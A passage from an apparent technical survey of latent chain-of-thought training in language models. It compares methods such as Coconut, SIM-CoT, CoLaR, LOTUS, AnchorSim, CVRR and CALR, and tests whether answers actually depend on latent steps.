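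If intermediate text helps guide a model's reasoning, we might expect training without it to do worse. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2 on GSM8k-Aug using final answers alone and found, as Hao and colleagues had, that the latent steps brought no improvement over answering immediately. The gradient was concentrated on the first of the six latent steps. The validation loss fell, levelled off, then rose again.

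The larger gradient at the first latent step is partly to be expected, because the answer can attend to every latent step directly and the first also affects it through all the later ones. This differs from the usual problem, in which the signal fades as it travels back through many steps and leaves the first with the weakest gradient. Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shortcut in which the model relies on the first positions and leaves the rest unused. In a two-dimensional projection, they also saw the latent vectors drift away from the region occupied by embeddings of written reasoning, but such a projection can't show whether the vectors lost useful information.

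Coconut's curriculum gives each new latent step a nearby target in the next written sentence. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, gradients rose whenever a stage added a latent step, if they reset the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Without a reset, the optimiser's running averages of past gradients came from a stage with different inputs and suppressed the new signal.

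Skipping the curriculum can be worse than having no latent steps. On PrOntoQA, Coconut scored 99.8% with the curriculum and 52.4% without it. Guessing gives 50%, and a model trained to answer immediately scored 93.8%. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, cite these figures from Hao and colleagues and offer a proof that the curriculum is necessary.

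One paper treats training as imitation of an expert that produces ideal latent steps. Its first theorem shows that if a model learns from its own latent steps, and these are worse than the expert's, its success rate stays below the expert's by a fixed margin, however much data it trains on. The proof constructs an example with three possible latent states: a correct one, a shortcut and an irrelevant one. All the training data contains the shortcut, so the model learns it. This establishes that bad examples can teach bad latent steps, but it assumes that training without a curriculum supplies such examples.

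The second theorem says that with a curriculum, the gap to the expert shrinks roughly as

√((d log n + log(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of examples, d the number of parameters in a simplified model, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. It assumes that the curriculum is equivalent to drawing samples from the expert. To justify this, Zou and colleagues argue that Coconut's loss reaches its minimum only if the latent steps match the expert's. But the model also sees the question. If it can predict the remaining text from the question, it can reach the same minimum with latent steps that contain nothing. The theorem thus assumes away the problem of identification.

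Zhu and colleagues also made strong assumptions to explain how latent steps come to hold several search paths. They assumed that the first layer had already learned to copy the links and that every earlier stage had produced the right mixture of nodes. Their analysis explains how a search can grow by one link once it has begun, but not why a deeper model would develop a search if it could answer directly.

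The experiments support the claim that the stages help on arithmetic, but not that they are necessary. On ProsQA, a model trained with them still barely uses its latent steps.

### Errors that build up

Even a model that does use its latent steps faces a problem that written reasoning partly avoids. When a model picks a word, it discards small deviations in its hidden state, because the next pass starts from that word's usual embedding. A latent vector carries them forward. Zou and colleagues suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by a factor λ and adds fresh noise with variance σ² in each of D dimensions. After M steps, the expected squared error is

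E = Dσ² × (1 − λ²ᴹ) / (1 − λ²)

For six steps, this is 1.3 times the error of a single step if λ is 0.5, 6 times if λ approaches 1, and about 103 times if λ is 1.5. Whether errors grow seriously therefore depends on λ, which the theory does not specify. The formula also omits the prompt, which every latent step can attend to and might use to correct errors. A written chain removes only errors too small to change the chosen word, so a wrong number would remain in the chain.

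In Zou and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 on GSM8K, written reasoning tolerated added noise up to a threshold, while Coconut's accuracy began to fall as soon as noise was added. Coconut was much more robust on ProsQA. They attribute this to search tasks being more tolerant of imprecise vectors, but the removal tests suggest a simpler explanation, which is that noise in the latent steps does little harm because the answer hardly depends on them.

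Training on correct inputs can make errors worse at test time. Yerram and colleagues' method trains a model to predict each latent step from correct earlier ones, but at test time the model has to continue from its own predictions. Its early calculations were nearly as reliable as those in written chains, but its later ones were less reliable. When the researchers supplied a growing share of the correct latent steps, accuracy rose smoothly. With all the correct steps supplied, the model was close to as accurate as one given the correct written solution. So the compressed vectors held enough information, and most of the lost accuracy came from predicting them.

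In the LVR image model, accumulated errors explain only part of the gap between the latent vectors and the ideal ones. Similarity to the ideal vectors fell from 0.48 at the first position to 0.43 at the seventh. Giving the model five ideal vectors first raised the seventh to 0.48, so accumulated errors accounted for that difference. But the first vector was already far from its target, and no earlier latent errors could have affected it.

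### Slow and unstable training

Training on written reasoning takes little compute because the correct solution is known in advance, so the model can process every position in the solution in one parallel pass. According to *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026), training with n latent steps takes n + 1 sequential passes, and computing the gradient requires storing the intermediate results of all of them. Yerram and colleagues estimate that their parallel method makes each training update about twice as fast as CODI's.

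This drawback discourages long latent chains, and longer chains haven't clearly improved accuracy anyway. Yerram and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-1B with CODI on MATH, a set of competition problems. It scored 8.5% with 6 latent steps, 9.9% with 10 and 7.9% with 20, compared with 23.8% for written reasoning. They cite the SIM-CoT researchers' finding that the vectors become more alike as their number grows, so extra steps would add little. Latent vectors also differ from the word embeddings the model received as inputs in pretraining, and Fahes and colleagues argue that a longer chain moves the model further from those inputs.

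They also measured accuracy on GSM8K at each stage of training Gemma2-2B with Coconut, which replaced a third of the written solution at a time. Accuracy fell from 44.7% with a written chain to 26.0%, 19.4% and finally 13.6%, about the same as the 14.0% for a model trained to answer immediately. This is what we would expect if the latent steps made up for none of the lost text. However, the model trained on only about 7,500 problems, a fiftieth of the number in GSM8k-Aug, so with more data it might have learned to do the missing reasoning in the latent steps.

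### Reinforcement learning on latent steps

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem several times, and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a common method, scores attempt j by its advantage, Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − μ)/σ, where Rⱼ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group of attempts. Written reasoning suits this method because the model samples each word from known probabilities, which training can adjust. Coconut's latent steps are deterministic, so repeated attempts produce the same vectors, and there are no sampling probabilities to adjust.

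To get around this, earlier researchers built each latent vector as a weighted mixture of the embeddings of likely words, and added random noise to the weights. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) describes three remaining obstacles:

- Noise can push the vectors into regions where the model no longer functions, and it then often fails to stop.
- The update to each word's weight is proportional to A(1 − e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the noise added to that word's score. If Δ is −1 in a successful attempt, the factor in brackets is −1.7, so training lowers the word's weight. This follows correctly from the noise distribution, since the lower score was part of a success, but the paper argues that it misdirects learning.
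- Averaging correct solutions can produce an incorrect one. In the problem about the company with 600 employees, a solution can begin with the promotions or with the bonuses. A written chain picks one, but a latent vector trained towards both may end up between them and represent neither.

Standard GRPO made training collapse every time. An existing version with noise raised average accuracy by 0.3 points on four easier benchmarks and lowered it by 2.6 on four harder ones. *Latent-GRPO* ignores attempts that run too long, lets only one correct attempt update the first latent step, and keeps the noise positive. Training collapsed without the positive noise. With all three changes, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on the harder benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 41.7%. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning reached 37.5%, with chains about three times as long.

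Reinforcement learning can therefore work on latent steps, at least when they are mixtures of word embeddings and supervised training has already taught the model to use them. But a reward for the final answer has the same weakness as a loss on it, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not it depends on the latent steps. Kshirsagar's chess model, for example, made more legal moves after reinforcement learning but still didn't need the content of its latent steps.

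## Training signals that make the answer depend on latent steps

Several groups have changed the training objective to encourage models to use their latent steps, while leaving the prompt visible. Most of them take a target for each latent step from a written solution. Luo and colleagues instead reward a model when hiding its latent vectors changes its predictions.

### Written steps as targets

*SIM-CoT* adds a second language model, called the decoder, during training. The decoder receives latent step k and has to write out step k of the solution. In Walt's walking problem, the first latent step should let it write 4×6=24, and the second 4+24=28. If yₖₜ is token t of step k, the loss is

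L_step = −Σₖ Σₜ log P(yₖₜ | hₖ, earlier tokens of step k)

The decoder doesn't receive the question, so any information it uses beyond the words it has already generated must come from hₖ. Training minimises a weighted sum of the decoder's loss and the usual loss on the answer. The decoder isn't used after training, so it doesn't slow the model down.

Step targets were designed after Coconut failed with more latent steps. Its accuracy generally improved from one latent step to four, then fell to 12.5% with a fifth. In the failed model, the latent vectors had become nearly identical. They mostly held numbers and had lost operators such as plus and minus. Step targets kept training stable even with 16 latent vectors, and raised GPT-2's GSM8K score with Coconut from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% for written chains.

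CoLaR uses vectors as targets. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, divide a written solution into groups of c tokens and combine the embeddings e in each group:

target = (e₁ + … + e_c) / √c

Dividing by √c keeps the values about as spread out as in ordinary embeddings, whereas a plain average would shrink them. With plain averages, accuracy at c = 5 fell from 26.8% to 20.6%. For each number in the next latent vector, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then samples from that range. The loss is

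L_latent = E[(μ + σε − target)²] − α × ½ log(2πeσ²)

where ε is standard random noise. The first term pulls the samples towards the target. The second, with weight α, rewards some spread so that the model can try different solutions. A separate loss trains the model to predict the answer and one randomly chosen token from each group.

With Llama 3.2-1B, CoLaR scored 40.1% on GSM8K when each vector stood for two tokens and 26.8% when each stood for five. The same model scored 49.4% with written reasoning.

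LOTUS combines step targets with a looped model. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, place six blocks of latent positions after the question, one for each step of the solution. Each block has 25 positions in the Llama models and 13 in GPT-2. The model runs over all of them together six times. After the last loop, position j in block i has to predict token j of step i:

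L_step = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(yᵢⱼ | hᵢⱼ)

N is the number of tokens in the written steps. The full loss is the loss on the answer plus this term multiplied by a weight. The model doesn't read its predicted words back in, and only the hidden states are available when it answers.

These are the GSM8K results for models trained on GSM8k-Aug:

| Base model | At once | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS | Written chain |
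|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 42.0% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 28.8% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 38.3% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.5% | 61.1% | 64.1% | – | 71.7% |

SIM-CoT matches written reasoning with GPT-2 but trails it by 9 points with the 3B model. LOTUS stays within 1.5 points of written reasoning at every size tested. With the 3B model, LOTUS finished its reasoning 2.5 times as fast as a written chain. When the training solutions were full sentences instead of equations, it was 6.9 times as fast and about as accurate (68.1% against 68.4%).

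The step targets account for only part of LOTUS's advantage. Without them, the 3B model still scored 63.3%, 25 points more than a model that answers immediately. This version's training loss included no written steps, so most of that gain probably comes from the extra positions and loops.

### Informative steps that the answer can ignore

*CALR* points out that even with step targets, a model can satisfy both losses by producing informative latent vectors that its answer ignores. In its two examples, RoT reacts to the presence of latent positions but not to their content, while DLR-SFT bypasses them entirely.

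Cui and colleagues found that removing SIM-CoT's latent steps made almost no difference on ProsQA. On GSM8K, adding noise lowered SIM-CoT's accuracy much more than CODI's. Step targets may therefore have made SIM-CoT depend more on its latent steps in arithmetic, although noise that large can also break a model.

CoLaR depended on its latent steps on both datasets, perhaps because of its training inputs. During training, its inputs at the latent positions are compressed embeddings of the correct solution, which usually includes the final result. Reading the answer off those vectors is easier than working it out from the question. At test time the model has to produce the vectors itself, and if they are poor, it has little else it can use to find the answer. This would explain how CoLaR can need its latent steps and still score no higher than a model that answers immediately.

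The evidence for LOTUS comes from varying the number of loops. The 3B model was trained with six loops, and its accuracy at test time fell to 63.5% with four, 40.0% with two and 22.7% with one. Its one-loop accuracy is well below the 38.3% for immediate answers, so the model does not have a good way to answer directly. Some of the loss may occur because stopping early makes the model answer from hidden states that it never had to answer from in training.

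Models trained with fewer loops also did badly, scoring 14.6% with two and 52.6% with four. A shortage of layers can't explain the two-loop score, because two loops provide more layers in sequence than the single pass that scores 38.3%. The two-loop model could have matched the single pass by ignoring its latent positions, but it didn't learn to. So a model that can see the prompt won't necessarily learn to answer well directly from it.

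These tests show that the later loops matter, but not that each one carries out the next step of the solution. The loss applies only after the last loop, so nothing requires the model to do the second step in the second loop. When Fan and colleagues applied the loss after every loop, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 68.2%.

### The cost of annotated steps

All three methods need written solutions, preferably ones that divide neatly into short steps. GSM8k-Aug has hundreds of thousands of them, but few other tasks do. LOTUS also has to fix the number of blocks in advance. Six are enough for 99% of GSM8K problems, and the model has to write out the rest of any longer solution.

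Some methods need even more detailed annotation. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, train a model to reason while it is still reading the prompt. It processes the text in small chunks. After each chunk, a one-layer decoder writes a short thought, or nothing, and another small network compresses the thought into vectors that the model adds to the next chunk. The thoughts briefly take the form of words, so the method falls between written and latent reasoning. The loss is

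L = L_LM + Σᵢ L_T(zᵢ, zᵢ*)

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, and L_T compares the thought zᵢ with the correct one, zᵢ*. L_T therefore requires labels that give each correct thought and the earliest point in the prompt at which the model could have worked it out. If a coin starts on heads and Alice flips it, "tails" belongs right after her flip. Amos and colleagues produced these labels with rules for simple tasks and with another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where rules weren't enough.

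After training on coin-flip problems with up to 10 flips, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 98% on problems with 10 to 100 flips, while a model that answered immediately scored 55%, close to guessing. This suggests that the trained model updated a running state, although a circuit of constant depth could solve the same task. On GSM8K-style problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 42.2%, compared with 34.1% for immediate answers and 60.5% for written reasoning. The model often calculated the wrong quantity because the question came last. Repeating the question at the start of the prompt raised its score to 48.7% without further training.

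A model that imitates written solutions may also inherit their limits. Tan and colleagues consider this inevitable, so they added reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with CoLaR from 32.4% to 37.5%, above the 35.7% for written reasoning. The model still scored below written reasoning on GSM8K and MATH-500. On GSM8K, the number of latent steps fell from 47 to 13 while accuracy rose by a point, so most of the steps the model had learned by imitation were unnecessary.

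### Room for several hypotheses

Cui and colleagues argue that strict targets also prevent a latent vector from holding several possible solutions. They repeated their count of different answers in 100 samples per GSM8K problem, this time after each model had finished its latent steps:

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut (with their changed training) | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| CODI | 13.0 | 6.4 |
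| SIM-CoT | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| CoLaR | 3.2 | 7.6 |

The evidence for the trade-off is mainly one number, CoLaR's 3.2 with GPT-2. With Llama, CoLaR gave more varied answers than CODI, which has no step targets, and SIM-CoT did so with both base models. Varied answers are also an indirect sign of different hypotheses, because a model that is unsure will produce them too.

LOTUS provides some evidence against the trade-off. For problems with more than one valid solution, Fan and colleagues looked for numbers that occur only in a solution missing from the training target. In one problem, two solutions reach 108 through different intermediate results, and the latent positions showed 24 and 18, which come from the solution that wasn't in the target. Overall, 64% of such numbers were among the five most likely tokens at some latent position. With 150 positions, some could match by chance, but random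 numbers received much lower probabilities. Training with a strict target for one solution therefore didn't remove every trace of the others, though this doesn't show whether the model uses those traces.

### Withholding the answer in Coconut's early stages

Cui and colleagues also tried to get Coconut to use its latent steps by changing its curriculum in two ways, without adding a decoder or target vectors.

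One change was to reuse data from earlier stages, with examples from stage i appearing in proportion to i + 1. At stage 3, 40% of the examples come from stage 3, 30% from stage 2, 20% from stage 1 and 10% from stage 0. The model therefore keeps practicing how to continue a solution after only a few latent steps. The paper reports that this change raised GPT-2's GSM8K accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%, although one of its tables still lists 34.1% for the changed model.

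The other change was to the loss. In the early stages, the model has to predict only the next written step:

L′ₖ = −log P(rₖ₊₁ | x, h₁, …, h_K)

In the question about Tom, ordinary Coconut has to predict two more links and the answer after its first latent step, while the changed version has to predict only "Every terpus is a brimpus." This is meant to avoid repeatedly training the model to go straight from the question to the answer.

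They tested the changes on ProsQA, using the same large noise as before:

| Training | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Coconut | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Reused data only | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Next step only | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Both changes | 93.6% | 4.4% |

Either change alone left the model almost unaffected by noise, probably because reused examples ordinarily still end with the answer and so keep rewarding the model for jumping straight to it. With the next-step loss alone, later stages can replace any stepwise habit the model learned earlier. Aswal and colleagues' mixed-stage Coconut, which also returned to earlier stages, performed almost as well on ProsQA without its latent steps.

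The 4.4% score is far too low to support Cui and colleagues' conclusion that the two changes together remove the shortcut, since guessing between the two candidates would give about 50%. The near-zero scores of written chains under the same noise have the same problem. The model couldn't consistently choose the wrong candidate without information about which one is right, and the noise contains none, so it must usually be giving neither candidate.

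This may be because the new training taught the model to write the next link after some latent steps and the answer after others, so it may use the latent vectors to track its progress. Noise would destroy that cue, and the model might then name an intermediate category or produce nonsense. In that case, the form of its output depends on the latent steps, but the direct route to the answer could still be intact. Under the same noise, CoLaR's accuracy fell only to roughly the guessing rate.

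A better test would compare only the probabilities that the model gives to the two candidates. If the correct one still had the higher probability 90% of the time, the model would still be using the shortcut, whereas a figure near 50% would mean that the answer depends on the latent steps. Less disruptive replacements, such as one fixed vector of normal size, would also help. Without such a test, the recipe's only certain effect is that clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points, or 21 of the 500 problems.

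### Rewarding a difference in predictions

AnchorSim, which Luo and colleagues introduced in November 2026, doesn't specify what the latent vectors should contain. It applies to image-reasoning models that alternate between text and blocks of latent vectors. For each word of the reasoning text, the model makes one prediction, p, with its earlier latent vectors in view and another, p̃, with them hidden. The anchoring loss is

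L_anchor = −average of JSD(p, p̃)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the two predictions apart. The gradient passes only through p, so training moves the normal prediction away from the one made without latents.

On its own, this loss doesn't distinguish between useful and harmful differences. Suppose the model is split evenly between two options when its latent vectors are hidden. The divergence is 0.31 bits whether the vectors make it certain of the right option or the wrong one. When the model's prediction is already right with the vectors hidden, the loss even rewards moving away from that prediction.

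AnchorSim therefore adds a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the model that also sees the correct answer. If q is the teacher's prediction, the full loss is

L = average of JSD(q, p) + λ L_anchor

The first term pulls the model towards reasoning that leads to the correct answer, and λ sets how much the difference counts.

The paper isn't entirely clear about which inputs are removed for the second prediction. Its formula removes only the latent vectors, but according to its introduction, the input image is removed too. If the image is removed, a model could lower the loss by relying more on the image, without using its latent vectors.

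Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to produce latent blocks, then continued training with AnchorSim. To test both versions, they altered the first latent block in a solution and let the model generate everything after it again:

| | Before AnchorSim | After AnchorSim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with latents unaltered | 52% | 60% |
| Answers that changed | 15–17% | 29–37% |
| Largest loss of accuracy | None | 9 points |

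Altering the written reasoning changed about as many answers in both versions, so the model hadn't simply become more fragile. Another test compared how strongly changes to the latents and to the text affected the answer's probability, with the rest of the solution held fixed. AnchorSim narrowed the gap by 61% when the blocks were deleted and by 44% when they were shuffled, but changed it little when they were replaced with blocks from another sample.

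The share of changed answers is weaker evidence than the loss of accuracy, because AnchorSim trains the model to make different predictions without its latents. When the latents were altered, accuracy fell to about 51%, close to its level before AnchorSim, as we would expect if the improvement depended on what the latents contain. Even so, roughly two thirds of the model's answers stayed the same.

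On nine visual benchmarks, the average score rose from 48.9% for the original model to 59.7% after the first stage of training and 62.4% after AnchorSim. AnchorSim therefore contributed 2.7 of the 13.5 points gained. Much of the earlier gain came from a maze-planning benchmark, where the first stage raised the score from 9.3% to 74.8%. To separate the two parts of the loss, Luo and colleagues trained a version with the teacher alone. Adding the anchoring term improved scores on all three benchmarks they compared, including a 4.2-point gain on V*, which tests finding small details in images. Pushing the model to use its latents therefore seems to help modestly.

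Researchers had already used similar objectives to make models' answers depend on the input image. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model when masking the image changes its predictions, and penalizes predictions that are too spread out. *CPPO* (2026) makes two altered copies of each image, one that loses relevant information and one that keeps it. Training then pushes the model's predictions away from those for the first copy and towards those for the second.

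A version of this for latent steps could address AnchorSim's main weakness. In the pointer puzzle, the third latent step could be replaced with one from another puzzle. The answer should stay at F if the other puzzle's chain had also reached F, and change to E if it had reached E. A model that merely reacts to any change in its latent vectors would fail the first case.

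## Blocking the answer's access to the prompt

AnchorSim rewards a model for using its latent vectors but leaves the direct route open. A designer can close that route instead, which removes the prompt x from the formula for the answer in the first section's causal model:

y = g(h₁, …, h_T)

The answer now depends on the prompt only through the latent steps, so a model whose latent steps carry no information about the prompt can only guess. But every latent step can still attend to the prompt, so blocking the answer's access doesn't determine what the steps compute.

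### Answers from the written chain alone

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, closed the direct route for written reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B reads a question and writes a chain of limited length, 100 tokens for GSM8K. The researchers then remove the question, and the same model has to predict the answer from the chain. Gradients can't flow back through a choice of words, so they train the model by reinforcement learning with the reward

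R = log P(y | chain) − log P₀(y | chain₀)

P₀ is the original model and chain₀ is a chain that it wrote for the same question. A second model trained in the same way could still see the question when it answered:

| Task | Before training | Question visible | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
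| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |

The gains over the first column overstate how much the reasoning improved. MMLU questions have four options, so the untrained model's 21.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing, and it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Comparing the last two columns is fairer, but removing the question may explain little of the 6-point gap on GSM8K, because a model trained without one of the gradient terms reached 62.2% with the question removed.

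The researchers tested whether the answers depended on the chains by deleting tokens, cutting off either end, or replacing characters or digits, at five levels of severity. On average, the model that couldn't see the question when answering lost more points than the model that could: 25.0 more on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On the sums, it lost 1.5 points less. Replacing a fifth of the characters in the chains for the sums made both models lose about half of their correct answers. A model that can't add fifteen numbers without a chain needs the chain whether or not it can see the question, so blocking access to the question makes the most difference on tasks the model can answer directly.

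Viteri and colleagues don't claim that the chain shows how the model found its answer. The model could work out the answer while processing the question and then write a justification, or it could encode the question in the chain and solve it only when answering. They think both are unlikely, partly because training penalises chains that depart from the original model's way of writing. Llama's chains also helped Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2 predict the answers, and GPT-2 is too weak to decode an elaborate code. Neither safeguard applies to latent vectors by default, because they have no ordinary style to depart from and other models usually can't use them.

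### Attention masks

An attention mask can stop the answer positions from attending to the question without changing the rest of the model. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for written reasoning. The mask blocks less information than removing the question would, because the hidden states at the reasoning positions were computed with access to the question, and the answer can still attend to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that any information about the question already in those states remains available. Viteri and colleagues' model, by contrast, has to compute new states from the text of the chain.

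On ARC-Challenge, replacing Llama-3.1-8B's chains with dots changed 13.6% of answers for the original model and 14.0% after training on altered chains and misleading questions. The figure was 56.0% with the mask alone and 62.4% with both the mask and the training, so the mask accounts for nearly all of the increase. A model choosing among four options with no information would change about 75% of its answers, so some information probably still got through. The answer options stayed visible, and the dots may have passed on part of the question if they could attend to it.

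Masking the prompt from the answer in Coconut would leave the same gap, because the answer could still attend to the keys and values stored at every layer for each latent position. These hold far more than the single vector passed from one step to the next.

Information can also leak through other positions. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) blocks the answer from attending to an image, so that only the latent tokens can carry what the image shows. It also blocks the question tokens from the image, because they could pass the same content to the answer. A second stage of training restores normal attention. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) gradually closes off the image and question during training, but it too uses full attention at test time. Once full attention returns, a model may go back to bypassing its latents, so it needs the same replacement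 tests as any other.

Measuring attention is not enough to tell whether a model needs its latent reasoning steps. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* reports that the answers of one LanteRn model placed 0.24% of their attention on the model's own latents, and 1.43% on zeros that replaced those latents.

### A decoder that never sees the image

Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, keep the block in place at test time. Their method, CVRR, appeared in September 2026 and uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The image and question pass through the first 21 layers as usual. CVRR then splits the hidden states into those at the question's positions, h₁, and those at the image's positions, v. It runs layer 21 three more times with a small trained adapter, updating the question's states and keeping the image's fixed:

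hₜ = ½ hₜ₋₁ + ½ f(hₜ₋₁, v), for t = 2, 3, 4

After the last round, CVRR discards v and everything the model stored while processing the image. The layers above the loop receive h₄, which has one vector for each question token. The layers below use keys and values from a separate run over the question without the image. The decoder's only other input is the answer tokens it has already produced. It therefore has direct access to the question, but information about the image can reach it only through the loop.

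In the table, each MMVP pair consists of two similar images with the same question, and it counts as correct only if both answers are right. The number of rounds includes the first, ordinary run of layer 21.

| Model | V* | MMVP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, image visible | 79.6% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the same data, image visible | 80.6% | 52.0% |
| CVRR, four rounds | 81.2% | 52.7% |
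| CVRR, two rounds | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| CVRR, one round | 75.4% | 22.7% |
| CVRR, four rounds without rereading the image | 69.1% | 18.0% |
| Best of six other latent methods with the same block | 39.8% | 2.7% |

Hiding the image from the decoder did not lower CVRR's scores on these benchmarks. The other methods, retrained with their alternative routes closed, scored about the same on V* as a version of CVRR given no image (37.2%). Making a channel the only route for information doesn't teach a model to put the information there. CVRR avoids this problem by starting from states that already contain what the decoder needs. Before any training, the model scored 75.4% when Park and colleagues passed only the question's states from an intermediate layer to the layers above, and 75.9% when they also passed the image's states.

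Replacing CVRR's final state with one from an example with a different answer cut its V* accuracy from 81.2% to 14.0%. Accuracy was 36.1% with a state computed from a blank image and 35.6% with noise. On MMVP, swapping the states of two images with the same question lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%. These two figures add up to 100% because each question has two options, the paired images have opposite answers, and the swap gives the decoder exactly what it would have received for the other image. The result confirms that the block works, but no other result was possible if it did.

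With another base model, Gemma-3-4B, swapping lowered accuracy by only 7.3 points, from 40.3%. Little useful information about the image seems to have reached the answer, even though it could only get there through the loop.

### Reliance and valid reasoning

*CALR* (October 2026) measures its two requirements, reliance and valid reasoning, separately. The model relies on its latents if deleting them while keeping the question the same changes its distribution over answers. The reasoning is valid if a fixed decoder can recover a correct solution to the problem from the latents alone.

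To measure reliance, the researchers gave the answer pass latents from another problem, one fixed set of latents for every problem, random vectors of normal size, or none. They also hid the question from the answer pass while keeping the latents. For valid reasoning, they converted the latents into text and counted the share of the reference solution's arithmetic steps that appeared in it. Comparing the same text with another problem's solution showed how many steps would match by chance. The accuracy figures come from 300 GSM8K problems:

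| | RoT | DLR-SFT | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with own latents | 43.0% | 53.0% | 64.3% |
| Latents from another problem | 42.0% | 53.0% | 1.4% |
| One fixed set of latents | 43.0% | 53.0% | 1.1% |
| Latents deleted | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Question hidden from the answer pass | 2.0% | 1.0% | 61.9% |
| Steps recovered, same problem | 1% | 53% | 74% |
| Steps recovered, another problem | 1% | 13% | 7% |

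RoT meets the paper's definition of reliance, even though one fixed set of latents works equally well for every problem. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) found a similar result in models that reason about images, where keeping only the markers around the latent block preserved 78% to 100% of the gain in several settings.

CALR gets both properties by training the latents through a reader that can't see the question. It first renders each written solution as a picture of text and compresses the picture into 32 vectors. A reader learns to produce the answer and the solution from those vectors alone, and its weights are then frozen. Next, Qwen3-VL-4B learns to generate 32 vectors z from the question x, with the loss

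L = −log P(y | z) − η log P(c | z) − λ log Q(c | z)

Here c is the written solution, P is the frozen reader, Q is a frozen model that reads text from images, and η and λ are weights. Ordinary latent training would use P(y | z, x) in the first term, so the answer could come from x. The frozen reader also makes it harder for the model to develop a private code, much as the penalty for unusual chains did in Viteri and colleagues' training.

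At test time, one version of CALR answers through the frozen reader, without further access to the question. A second version answers with the original model, which has access to the question but was trained to answer without it for part of its training. The table shows the second version.

### A required channel without required steps

If the answer position can't attend to the arrows in the pointer puzzle, the model might still work out the answer, F, in the pass that produces its first latent step, and copy it through the others. Or it might copy the arrows into the latent vectors and follow them in the answer pass. In both cases, deleting the latent steps ruins the answer, even though the model doesn't take one hop per step.

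*CALR* includes a model whose answers depend on the latents even though no latent vector builds on an earlier one. CALR learns to generate all 32 latents in one pass before it learns to generate them in sequence. At the one-pass stage, answering through the reader that has no access to the question, the model scored 51.2% on GSM8K, compared with 26.2% for a model trained to answer immediately. CVRR is a similar case on V*, where it scored 75.4% before repeating its layer. Its gain on MMVP was much larger and came almost entirely with the second round, but part of that may be due to training, because the one-round version has no trained adapter.

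A sufficiently deep task would rule out these alternatives. If no latent step uses another's result, each comes from one pass over the prompt and the answer takes one more, so the longest path is 2L layers. A task that needs more than 2L layers therefore forces at least one latent step to build on another. All K steps would be necessary only if the task needed more than KL layers, because leaving out one step still leaves K passes. For a 12-layer model with six latent steps, these thresholds are 24 and 72 layers, out of the 84 available. With pointer doubling, however, even 24 layers could in principle be enough for thousands of hops.

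Limiting what the latents can hold prevents the model from copying the prompt into them. In a puzzle with 26 letters and one arrow from each, storing the arrows takes 26 × log₂ 26, or about 122 bits. A GPT-2 vector has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each come to 12,288 bits. A model can't use all of that space reliably, but the whole list would still fit easily. If the latents could pass on only a single letter, the answer pass would have no arrows to follow, and the model would have to make every hop earlier. It could still find F in one pass over the prompt, so the capacity limit must be combined with a task that needs more than L layers.

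Since few tasks have a known minimum depth, experimenters also need to change individual steps and rerun the later ones. In the puzzle, replacing the second latent step with one that represents C should change the third step to E, as well as changing the answer. Deleting or reordering steps can also reveal copying, but only if the experimenters rerun the later steps. Otherwise, one of those steps may still contain an intact copy of the answer.

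CALR reports tests of this kind on its sequential version, which generates four blocks of eight vectors. While generating the later blocks, the model received zeros in place of the earlier ones, but the answer pass still received the original earlier blocks. Accuracy fell from 63.8% to 38.7% with zeros, and to 45.4% with blocks from another problem instead. The one-pass model, made to generate its vectors in four blocks, stayed at 51% throughout.

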